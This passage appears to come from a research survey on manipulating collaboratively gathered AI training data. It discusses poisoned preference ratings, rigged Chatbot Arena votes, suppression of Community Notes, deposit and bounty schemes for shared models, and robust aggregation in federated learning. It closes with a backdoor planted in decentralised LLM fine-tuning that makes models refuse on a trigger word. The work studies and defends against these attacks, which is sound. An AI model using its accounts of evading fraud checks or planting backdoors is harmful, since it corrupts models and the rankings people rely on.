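Two-choice questions exaggerate the effect, because a model that had only become unsure would choose the false answer half the time. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model gave its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 training examples. But in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers.

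Insecure code was easier to teach. After the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model produced a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming answers. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely, while a new fact has to displace existing knowledge. The attack looks weaker when developers train directly on pairs of answers instead of on separate approvals and rejections. With that method, poisoned content appeared in only 5% of open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two results as comparable.

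A developer could discard repetitive prompts before training on the ratings, but a search for exact duplicates would probably miss the attack, because varying the wording did not weaken it. Limiting the number of ratings per user would help more, but only if users cannot easily open new accounts.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Ratings also determine how models rank against each other. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each model. Developers use the same formula to fit reward models, which score single responses rather than whole models.

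The anonymity meant to stop people from voting for a favourite model is easy to break. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on the words in models' responses could tell, with more than 95% accuracy, whether a response to a well-chosen prompt came from a particular model. The researchers then simulated an attack using records of 1.7 million votes, rather than attacking the live site.

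| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the site picks the models at random and the favourite seldom appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on the other prompts can also help the favourite. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect the rank of a third. A vote against a close rival, for example, can help the favourite overtake it. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, voting only when the favourite appeared raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every vote raised it by about ten.

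When the top scores in a ranking are close, a few careless votes may decide which model comes first, even without fraud. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes changed the order at the top. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, this meant two votes out of 57,477. In both, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th.

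Some methods of manipulating rankings require no dishonest votes, so a reviewer checking individual votes would find nothing wrong. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) worked with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 contests in whichever language a model handled best compared with its rivals, and kept the genuine verdicts. Some models rose by as many as 15 places. Adding ten copies of another model could also raise a favourite by up to 15 places, if the favourite usually beat that model and the favourite's rivals did not. Together, the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

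The number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so it would take much more work to manipulate than the public dataset or the site's smaller rankings.

### Defences on the site

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*_account + *N* × *c*_action + *c*_detector.

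Here *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number each account may take, and the *c* terms are the costs of an account, an action and the initial classifier. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, nearly all the cost is the classifier, at about $440. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 prompts that lift a model from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this cost by hiding a watermark in the model's answers or checking them against its own logs.

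The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users before the researchers began working with it in 2024. It also discarded votes on responses that revealed a model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. At the time, its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Checks for suspicious voting are easy to evade. They compare a user's votes with those of normal visitors, so an attacker can follow the public ranking in some contests and cheat in the rest. In tests by Min and colleagues, making about 20% of the attacker's votes normal lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. Discarding votes for unlikely winners still left gains of at least six places. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, which would expose attackers who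 copied them but also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the site's current policy. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and treats votes cast before the model's public release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not mention vote fraud or logins, so it is hard to tell to what extent the site implemented the planned defences.

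Fleisig and colleagues know of no leaderboard that protects against copied models or slanted prompts. They propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which would limit the effect of thousands of prompts in one language. They also tested scoring that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from copied models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

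Rigged votes could also affect how models behave, because developers train models on user votes. Arena says its users have cast more than 82 million votes. In October 2026, it reported using 5 million of them, along with scores based on written criteria, to train an image model that then reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Another remedy is to count votes differently. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes correcting or explaining posts on the social network X, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system used to decide by simple majority, which let the larger side win every dispute. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced this rule on 28 February 2022 with a formula that favours notes supported by people who usually disagree.

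The formula predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n.

The general mean *μ* reflects how favourably people rate notes overall. The term *i*_u is the rater's leniency, and *i*_n is the note's quality. The last term, the match of viewpoints, is positive when the rater's viewpoint *f*_u and the note's viewpoint *f*_n have the same sign, and negative when the signs differ. The program has no direct information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, much as film services predict what a customer will like.

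*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives the basic rule for publication: *i*_n must be above 0.4 and *f*_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose 80 raters belong to a northern bloc with viewpoint +1, and 20 belong to a southern bloc with viewpoint −1. All are equally lenient, so *i*_u is 0, and *μ* is 0.3. Every northerner finds a partisan note helpful and every southerner finds it unhelpful, so

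0.3 + *i*_n + *f*_n = 1

0.3 + *i*_n − *f*_n = 0.

Adding the two equations gives *i*_n = 0.2, and subtracting them gives *f*_n = 0.5. The table compares this note with one that three quarters of each bloc like.

| Note | North in favour | South in favour | All in favour | *i*_n | *f*_n | Published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Shared | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0.00 | Yes |

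A majority vote would publish both notes and rank the partisan one higher. The formula attributes the northerners' enthusiasm to their viewpoint and publishes only the shared note. A curator of training data could score chatbot answers the same way, so that one large group of raters could not alone decide what a model learns.

### Coordinated raters and AI note writers

The formula gives each member of the smaller bloc more influence. If three of the 15 southerners who liked the shared note rate it unhelpful instead, southern support drops to 60% and *i*_n to 0.375. The note then stays unpublished, although 72% of all raters still like it.

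Promoting the partisan note takes more work. Northerners would have to open accounts and vote like southerners until the program gave those accounts a southern viewpoint. With 14 such accounts, 14 of 34 apparent southerners would support the note, and *i*_n would rise just above 0.4. The numbers would differ on X, where the program must estimate every term from incomplete ratings, but suppression would probably still be easier.

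*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports a test of suppression that ran the system's public code on simulated ratings. A minority of the simulated raters deliberately marked down helpful notes, and the paper concludes that the system is vulnerable to this. The other raters behaved exactly as the system's formula assumes, so real disagreements that fit the formula less well did not cause this result.

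The program excludes raters whose votes consistently conflict with the final decisions. This should catch someone who rejects every good note, but a group that votes normally and attacks only a few chosen notes would be harder to detect. The filter may also exclude honest people with unusual views. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it waits for more ratings before settling the status of a promising note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, leaves these protections out of its analysis, so an attack that defeats the basic formula might fail on the live site.

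Since 2025, X has also allowed AI programs to write notes. People still rate these notes, and a program can gain or lose the right to submit more depending on how helpful raters with different viewpoints find its work. A group that can suppress notes could therefore influence which programs keep writing and what their developers train them to write. Even without manipulation, the ratings reward notes that both sides accept, which may make a program less likely to write accurate notes on the most divisive subjects.

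## Deposits and payments for good data: Microsoft's shared-model experiment

OpenAssistant's volunteers risked only points when they sent in bad work. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, proposed putting money at risk. They designed a public model that anyone can use for free and train by sending a labelled example, such as a film review marked positive or negative. No staff check the examples. In one version, contributors pay a deposit and lose it if their data looks wrong. In another, they share a bounty for improving the model.

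The model runs in a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers keep and check together. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It cannot make anyone pay a fine later, so it has to collect the money for any penalty in advance.

Every change to the blockchain requires a fee, so the researchers used very simple models. Their first was a perceptron with one weight for each of 100 common words. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review based on the total. When it gets a new example wrong, it adjusts the weights of the words in that example. In May 2019, adding an example cost about 19 to 26 US cents.

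### Deposit, refund and take

Harris and Waggoner call the version with deposits "self-assessment" because it uses the model itself to judge the data. It has to start with a model that already gives mostly correct answers.

1. A contributor sends an example *x* with a label *y* and a deposit *d*. The contract trains the model on the example at once.
2. A waiting period follows, in which anyone who disagrees can send the same example with a different label. Harris and Waggoner suggest a week or more.
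3. The contributor then asks for a refund. If the current model gives *x* the label *y*, the contract returns the whole deposit and adds one to the contributor's count of verified examples.
4. If the model gives a different label, other contributors who have at least one verified example can each claim part of the deposit.

Each claimant's part is

*r* = *d* × *n* / *N*,

where *n* is the claimant's count of verified examples and *N* is the total for all contributors. After a longer wait, anyone can take what is left.

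The formula gives some protection against Sybil attacks. Someone who loses a deposit can use a second account to claim part of it back, but only in proportion to that account's verified examples. Spreading the same verified examples over ten accounts would not increase the total they could claim.

The deposit also rises when updates come close together. This makes a burst of bad examples expensive, but also makes correcting them expensive, because the first people to respond pay the higher deposit.

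Suppose Ana, who is honest, has nine verified examples, and Ben, who is hostile, has one. Ana deposits 50 and labels a negative review correctly. Ben deposits 100 and labels another negative review as positive. If the model still recognises negative reviews when the waiting period ends, Ana gets her refund and now has 10 of the 11 verified examples, so she can claim 100 × 10/11 ≈ 91 of Ben's deposit. If Ben has by then trained the model to call such reviews positive, he gets his refund instead and has 2 of the 11 verified examples, so he can claim 50 × 2/11 ≈ 9 of Ana's deposit.

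| | Model still correct | Ben has corrupted the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana's gain or loss | +91 | −50 |
| Ben's gain or loss | −100 | +9 |
| Left for whoever claims it later | 9 | 41 |

In both cases the model trained on Ben's example. A forfeited deposit punishes a bad contribution but does not keep it out.

### Who made money in the simulations

The evidence for this scheme comes from simulations. In the first, a perceptron was initially trained on 2,000 of 25,000 IMDB film reviews, and two simulated contributors supplied the rest. The hostile contributor was willing to pay deposits about twice as large as the honest one's but sent examples a sixth as often. According to the project's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Simulation*, accuracy stayed at around 79% and the honest contributor made a profit.

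Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, repeated the test with three datasets: the film reviews, news articles marked reliable or unreliable, and fitness-tracker records of people running or cycling. He tried the perceptron on each, along with naive Bayes, which counts how often each feature occurs with each label, and a nearest-centroid classifier, which compares a new example with the average example for each label. Every model started with 10% of the training data.

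| | Honest contributor | Hostile contributor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between updates | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong labels | 0.01% | 100% |

The honest contributor made a profit and the hostile one lost money in all nine combinations. On the film reviews, the hostile contributor lost most or all of the starting balance. Most of the models kept their accuracy. On the fitness data, naive Bayes and the nearest-centroid classifier stayed close to the 97.0% and 95.1% they reached when trained on all the data. The perceptron's accuracy there fell sharply several times before recovering. Harris thinks this may be because a perceptron learns nothing from examples it already gets right, so correct data did less to reinforce it.

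These conditions favored the honest contributor. The hostile contributor could deposit 100 per example, twice as much as the honest one, but could send only one example an hour. The honest contributor could send six an hour with deposits of 50 each, or 300 in total. The honest contributor also checked the model's accuracy on a test set before sending anything, and sent less when accuracy was low. Real contributors would need their own test data to do that. Harris leaves open how much honest contributors would have to spend to stop a much richer attacker.

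The simulations also could not test whether losing money would deter attackers. The simulated attacker followed a fixed program and kept sending wrong labels while losing money, whereas a real one might have given up early or found a better method.

### When the attacker moves the model first

The model used to judge the data is also trained on it. According to Harris, if the hostile contributor corrupts the model, it rejects honest labels, and the attacker can then report them as bad and take part of the deposits. In his simulations, with few verified examples, the attacker could never claim most of this money at first. The unclaimed money stayed in the contract for nine days, after which either contributor could take it.

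An attacker's small verified record is a weak safeguard if the attack lasts, because once the model's predictions match wrong labels, the contract refunds the deposits on them and counts them as verified. In the example above, if the corrupted model's predictions match ten of Ben's wrong labels while Ana has no new examples verified, Ben has 11 of the 20 verified examples and can claim more than half of each deposit Ana loses.

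Harris and Waggoner answer that deposits and transaction fees make such an attack costly, and that users can go back to an earlier version of the model because the blockchain preserves its history. People can also clean the collected data and train a new model on it. According to the project's code page, Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, contributors would probably notice a badly performing model and stop sending data. Harris recommends that users keep hidden test sets or rely on an organisation that publishes ratings based on its own hidden test sets.

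These are sensible ways to limit the damage, but going back to an earlier version does not return the deposits that honest people have already lost. Someone also has to notice the problem, which again takes either careful users or trustworthy test data, and the scheme was meant to avoid relying on an outside party with a test set.

A backdoor attack could cost an attacker less than submitting wrong labels did in the simulations. If the attacker sends examples that contain a rare trigger, hardly any honest data will contradict them, so the model's predictions may still match their labels when the waiting period ends. The attacker would then get the deposits back and pay only the fees. Neither paper reports a test of this. The attack would be harder against the simulated review models, which used only the 1,000 most common words as input, but an attacker could perhaps use an unusual combination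 of those words as the trigger.

The rule can also penalize people who contribute good data. An honest example teaches the model most when the model gets it wrong, which is also when the contributor risks losing the deposit. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that people may prefer to send examples the model already agrees with, which would bias it towards what it knows. They suggest rejecting duplicates and near-duplicates. Contributors also risk their deposits on ambiguous examples, such as "The movie is okay" when the only labels are "happy" and "sad". And if nobody sends bad data, there are no forfeited deposits to share, so honest people pay fees and earn nothing. On its code page, Microsoft welcomes this outcome because it expects people to contribute to improve models they use.

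### Paying for a measured fall in error

The second version borrows from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of an event and earn money by moving the market's forecast closer to the truth. Here a provider, such as a company or university, puts up a bounty and supplies a test set. Let *L*(*h*) be the error of model *h* on that test set, on a scale from 0 to 1. A contributor whose data changes the model from *h*₍ₜ₋₁₎ to *h*ₜ receives

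*L*(*h*₍ₜ₋₁₎) − *L*(*h*ₜ).

If the error rises, the amount is negative and comes out of the contributor's stake of 1 unit. Suppose the error starts at 0.50 and three people contribute in turn.

| Contributor | Error before | Error after | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, honest | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Second, hostile | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Third, honest | 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| Total | | | +0.20 |

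The intermediate errors cancel out because each is added once and subtracted once. Only the first and last remain, so the total is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, however many people take part. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1.

For a larger bounty of *B* units, the contract repeats the calculation *B* times and drops anyone whose balance has fallen below 1. As long as nobody drops out, it pays

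*B* × [*L*(*h*₀) − *L*(*h*_T)],

where *h*₀ is the first model and *h*_T the last. Dropouts can change this sum, but no single round can pay more than 1, so the total still cannot exceed *B*.

This arrangement rewards good data much more than it punishes bad data. With a bounty of 100, the hostile contributor in the table loses 0.15 in the first round and drops out. From then on, the contract compares the third contributor directly with the first, and these two honest contributors end up gaining 10.00 and 10.15. Nobody can lose more than the stake of 1 unit, whatever the size of the bounty.

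The provider could also cheat by preparing a test set with wrong labels and anonymously contributing data that matches it. To prevent this, the provider splits the test set into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each before anyone contributes. The contract picks ten parts at random for the provider to reveal, so contributors can check the labels. The hashes stop the provider from swapping the other 90 parts. Any unspent bounty stays locked in the contract, so the provider has no reason to want contributors to fail.

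Microsoft's *Leveraging blockchain to make machine learning models more accessible* (2019) reports a simulation of this version in which contributors submitted about 8,000 film reviews to train a perceptron. The model became more accurate, contributors who sent good data made money, and those who sent bad data lost theirs. Gauntlet later based payments on loss reduction in a live training run.

An independent test set removes the circular weakness because contributors cannot change it. But someone who plants a backdoor still loses no money if the test set lacks the trigger, and can earn money if the same data improves the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

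### A private test in federated learning

Later researchers have tried to prove that their payment rules make honesty worthwhile. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send back the changed parameters. The server tests every submission on a small private set of clean examples. If the error is below a threshold, the server pays a reward *R* and includes the submission in the shared model. Otherwise it rejects the submission and pays nothing.

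Let *C* be the participant's cost and *p* the probability of passing the test. The expected profit is

*p* × *R* − *C*.

The first theorem is that honest work pays if *R* is greater than *C*/*p*. The second is that poisoning loses money if poisoned submissions almost never pass. With the paper's reward of 10 and cost of 2, they must pass less than 20% of the time.

In the experiments, 100 simulated participants trained models to recognise handwritten digits, and the server had 200 test examples. The attackers trained on wrong labels. When half the participants were attackers, the final model was 96.7% accurate, compared with 43.5% when the server averaged all contributions. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 80.7% and 35.4%. But as in the Microsoft simulations, the attackers kept attacking even though it was never profitable. The experiments show that the test filtered out crude poisoning,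 but they are little evidence of whether payment would change anyone's behaviour.

The proof also doesn't cover participants who skip the training. Once the shared model is good, someone could send it back unchanged, pass the test and collect the reward. The threshold of 2.5 was also lenient. If the error is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten digits equal probability scores about 2.3 and passes. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

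### Auctions that assume a quality score

A different approach treats data as something to buy. Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, propose an auction for institutions such as hospitals and publishers. (DSIC stands for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, which means that telling the truth is each participant's best choice whatever the others do.) Each provider declares what it would cost them to share a dataset. The buyer gives the dataset a quality score *q* and estimates how much it would improve the model, *φ*, then ranks the providers by

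declared cost / (*q* × *φ*).

The buyer accepts providers in order, starting with the lowest figure, until their declared costs use up the budget. In auctions of this kind, the buyer pays each accepted provider the highest cost they could have declared and still been accepted. (The paper's formula gives the lowest such cost, apparently by mistake, since its proofs require the highest.) A provider who declares a higher cost therefore cannot increase their payment and may lose the sale.

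The theorem proves that providers will be honest about their costs, but it assumes honesty about the data, because it requires scores that the buyer can verify and providers cannot manipulate. The proposed quality score measures cleanliness, variety, novelty and complete metadata, and a well-formatted false document could score well on all four. Poison Fountain's faulty code passed one set of public filters nearly as often as ordinary code. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *φ* are noisy and that adversarial changes to the data may distort them.

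The claim that payments stay within the budget also fails, because the rule limits only the declared costs. Suppose the budget is 10 and two providers with equally useful data declare costs of 4 and 5. The buyer accepts both, since the costs add up to 9. Each provider is paid the most it could have declared and still been accepted, which is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, so the payments come to 11.

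### Comparing contributors with each other

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, do without a trusted test set. They compare each contributor's data with everyone else's. For data made up of single numbers, the program picks one value *T* from the other contributors' data and calculates the penalty

[*F*_own(*T*) − *F*_others(*T*)]²,

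where *F*(*T*) is the share of values at or below *T*. In the practical version, the program first adds some of the others' data to the contributor's own. For text or images, a neural network converts each item into several hundred numbers, and the program averages the penalties.

Clinton and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest and all the data comes from the same distribution, a contributor can gain almost nothing by lying. The possible gain shrinks as the datasets grow. If the two sides of the comparison contain 5,000 items each, lying can lower the expected penalty by at most 0.0001. Sending more genuine data also lowers the expected penalty.

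The experiment tested the rule on questions about encyclopedia articles. When one contributor doubled a dataset of 500 questions by adding fakes written by a small language model, the average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 genuine questions and as many fakes, it rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Simpler statistical comparisons also detected these fakes, but they don't offer the same guarantee against cleverer ones.

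So the rule discourages people from padding their data to earn more, but its assumptions are hard to meet in an open project. A hospital with unusual patients would pay a penalty for accurate records, and someone with enough accounts could supply most of the data that everyone else has to match. A small amount of poison would also be hard to notice, because poisoning 1% of a contributor's items changes each share *F*_own(*T*) by at most one percentage point.

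### Attackers who do not want the money

All these rules rest on the assumption that contributors care about the payment, and so does recent work. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines stakes with voting by committees of validators, and describes the participants as untrusted, "self-interested, yet rational players". It considers deliberate poisoning and Sybil attacks, but the customer who orders the model still supplies the validation data.

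A deposit can stop someone who sends random labels for money, but someone with an outside motive treats it as part of the price of the attack. For example, a publisher of false stories who wants Harris's fake-news detector to classify them as reliable has little interest in the bounty. If the attack takes 250 examples and the publisher loses a $100 deposit on each, it costs $25,000 plus fees, which the publisher can compare with the cost of advertising.

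The calculation in the paper by Commey and colleagues changes in the same way. Let *G* be what an attacker gains outside the system if a poisoned submission gets in. Attacking is now better than staying away whenever

*p* × (*R* + *G*) > *C*.

With a reward of 10, a cost of 2 and crude poison that passes 1% of the time, an attacker profits only if *G* is more than 190, so the test protects the model well against attackers with little to gain. But a backdoor that passes 90% of the time makes money even when *G* is zero. If honest work always passes, the backdoor is more profitable than honest work when *G* is just over 1.

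Deposits still limit how much an attacker with a fixed budget can send, as the film-review simulation showed. Raising them tenfold would increase the publisher's bill to $250,000. But if the model wrongly rejects 2% of good examples, honest contributors would then lose an average of $20 per example, and many would leave.

In a theoretical analysis of prediction markets, *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) found that if everyone knows that a trader has an outside incentive, the market can in many cases still bring out all the available information. The trader makes a costly move to gain the others' trust. If the others are unsure whether the incentive exists, and it is large enough, this trust breaks down. The curator of an open project usually faces the same uncertainty, since anonymous contributors do not say who is paying them.

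Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, also tested real markets, making random trades in 817 of them to move their prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days, even though other traders could have profited by correcting the prices. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate. For a shared model, the nearest equivalent to that outside source is test data that contributors cannot influence.

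## Federated and decentralised fine-tuning: rejecting updates from other participants

Contributors to Microsoft's shared model sent their examples to a public blockchain, where anyone could read them. Hospitals and banks usually can't publish their records. In federated learning, they can keep their data and send a server only an update, which is the change that training made to their copy of the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, a step called aggregation, and sends out the resulting model for the next round. Decentralised fine-tuning has no server, so participants exchange updates or adapters directly.

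An update is a long list of numbers, so a curator can't tell what data produced it. A server with its own clean examples can test each update on them, as in the Bayesian incentive mechanism, but these tests can miss backdoors. Many projects have no clean examples, so they compare the updates with one another instead.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest way to combine updates *u*₁ to *u*ₙ from *n* participants is to take their mean:

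mean = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose each update is a single number, and five participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 54/5 = 10.8, although four of the five updates are close to 1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant who knows the other updates can set the mean to any value. To make it −1 in this example, the fifth participant would send 5 × (−1) − 4.0 = −9.

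The median is the middle value after sorting. Here it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the fifth participant sent 50 million. The trimmed mean drops a share *β* of the values at each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2*β*) × *n*).

With *β* = 0.2, the server drops 0.9 and 50 and averages the other three values to get 3.1/3 ≈ 1.03. For a real model, it applies either rule to each parameter separately.

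Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. (Researchers call participants who may send anything "Byzantine", and Krum was a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) Let *f* be the number of hostile participants the server wants to withstand. Each update gets the score

score(*i*) = sum of ‖*u*_i − *u*_j‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *u*_i,

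where ‖*u*_i − *u*_j‖ is the distance between two updates. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, with *f* = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01 each, 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and 50 scores about 4,792, so Krum picks 1.0.

Leaving distant updates out of the score prevents two attackers from manipulating the score together. If it covered all the other updates, one attacker could send an extreme update that dragged the average far away, and the other could send exactly that average, which always has the smallest total of squared distances.

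Krum selects a single update, which wastes the other participants' work. MultiKrum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners tend to prefer it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after the method was invented.

Norm bounding takes less computation than any of these. The server shrinks every update longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 2, the 50 in the example becomes 2 and the mean falls to 1.2. Gauntlet normalises updates for a similar reason.

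### Hostile updates within the normal spread

All these rules act on updates that are unusually large or far from the others. If the fifth participant had sent 1.1 instead of 50, no rule could have singled out that update, because an honest participant sent the same number. Its Krum score would tie for the lowest. The harm in one round would be small, but an attacker can push millions of parameters slightly in a chosen direction, round after round.

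Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far from the honest mean such an attacker can go. In their example, 24 of 50 participants are hostile and all send the same value. If two honest participants happen to send something more extreme in the same direction, 26 values lie at or beyond the attackers' value, so the attackers control the median. Baruch and colleagues put the limit at 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean. This is slightly too high, because they count two participants out of 50 when only the 26 honest ones vary by chance. Two out of 26 gives about 1.4 standard deviations, which is still a large shift for a median. The attackers don't need to see the honest updates, as they can estimate the mean and spread from their own data if everyone's data is similar.

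In one experiment, 12 of 51 simulated participants tried to plant a backdoor in a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The trigger was a bright square in one corner. Without an attack, the model was 59.6% accurate. Bulyan, in the last row, uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
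|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The plain mean did best because updates from 39 honest participants diluted the 12 hostile ones. The version of the trimmed mean in this test keeps only the 27 values nearest the median. If all 12 hostile values are among them, the rule discards only honest values and strengthens the attack by raising the hostile share from 24% to 44%. The plain mean isn't safe either, since a more aggressive version of the attack reached 100% success against it on a model for handwritten digits.

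*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an even simpler example, in which three honest participants send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which comes from an honest participant but moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest mean. This can happen whenever honest participants' updates differ in direction, as they often do late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

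### An honest majority with similar data

Every rule of this kind needs more honest participants than hostile ones. If five participants send 1 and five send −1, nothing in the numbers shows which group is honest. Bareilles and colleagues prove that no rule can limit the damage unless *n* is greater than 2*f*. Even then, for any rule there are cases in which

(squared error) ≥ *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) × (variance of the honest updates),

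where the error is the distance between the rule's result and the honest mean. With ten participants, the factor is 1/8 for one attacker and 2 for four attackers. MultiKrum's worst case is at least four times this minimum when fewer than a third of the participants are hostile and it averages *n* − *f* updates.

Recruiting more honest participants helps only if the hostile share falls. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied *m* participants with *k* examples each, a share *α* of them hostile. For a class of well-behaved problems, they showed that no method can have an error much below

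*α*/√*k* + 1/√(*km*),

and that the trimmed mean comes close to this. As *m* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. These rules count accounts, so a Sybil attack can also turn a minority of people into a majority of participants.

The variance in the bound by Bareilles and colleagues is a problem even without an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest participants draw their data from the same source, so that their updates differ only by chance. But a children's hospital and a cancer clinic have different patients, and their updates may differ for good reasons. If five honest hospitals send updates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0, and the two that need a change don't get it.

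In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) measured this loss of accuracy with 1,000 simulated participants who held different mixes of pictures. The plain mean, the trimmed mean and norm bounding each produced a model with 86.6% accuracy. MultiKrum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9% because it used a single participant's update in each round.

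### The 2021 reply: few participants are hostile

Shejwalkar and colleagues also argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger. Researchers had assumed that up to 25% of participants were hostile in papers on attacks, and up to 50% in papers on defences. Google uses federated learning to train word suggestions for its phone keyboard, Gboard, which had about a billion installations. To make up 25% of those, an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones.

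They repeated the attacks with far fewer hostile participants and with the plain mean as the only aggregation rule. In the middle column of the table below, 0.1% of participants trained on wrong data. In the last column, 0.01% sent updates that the attacker had designed directly.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% with wrong data | 0.01% with designed updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
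| Pictures | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Even when 1% of participants were hostile, norm bounding or another robust rule kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most tests. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against wrong data. The researchers considered deliberately designed updates unlikely in groups of up to about 100 banks or hospitals, because such participants sign contracts and use professionally maintained software.

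This is a convincing answer for a phone keyboard, although a ten-point loss caused by one participant in 10,000 is not trivial, and two of the four authors worked at Google. It covers only attacks that lower general accuracy, so it gives no assurance against backdoors. The hostile share can also be much larger when a small group fine-tunes a language model together. One hostile organisation among 16 is already 6% of the participants.

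### How one participant's backdoor spreads

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation in which sixteen participants fine-tuned a shared language model without a server. Each participant was connected to three neighbours and had a different mix of tasks. In each of 24 rounds, participants trained an adapter on their own data, sent it to their neighbours, and averaged it with the adapters they received.

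One hostile participant added a trigger word to 15% or 30% of its training instructions, depending on the dataset, and replaced their answers with a fixed refusal. It also ignored its neighbours' adapters, which would have diluted the backdoor. It aimed to make every participant's model refuse any request that contained the trigger. Such a backdoor is easy to overlook because safe models refuse some requests anyway.

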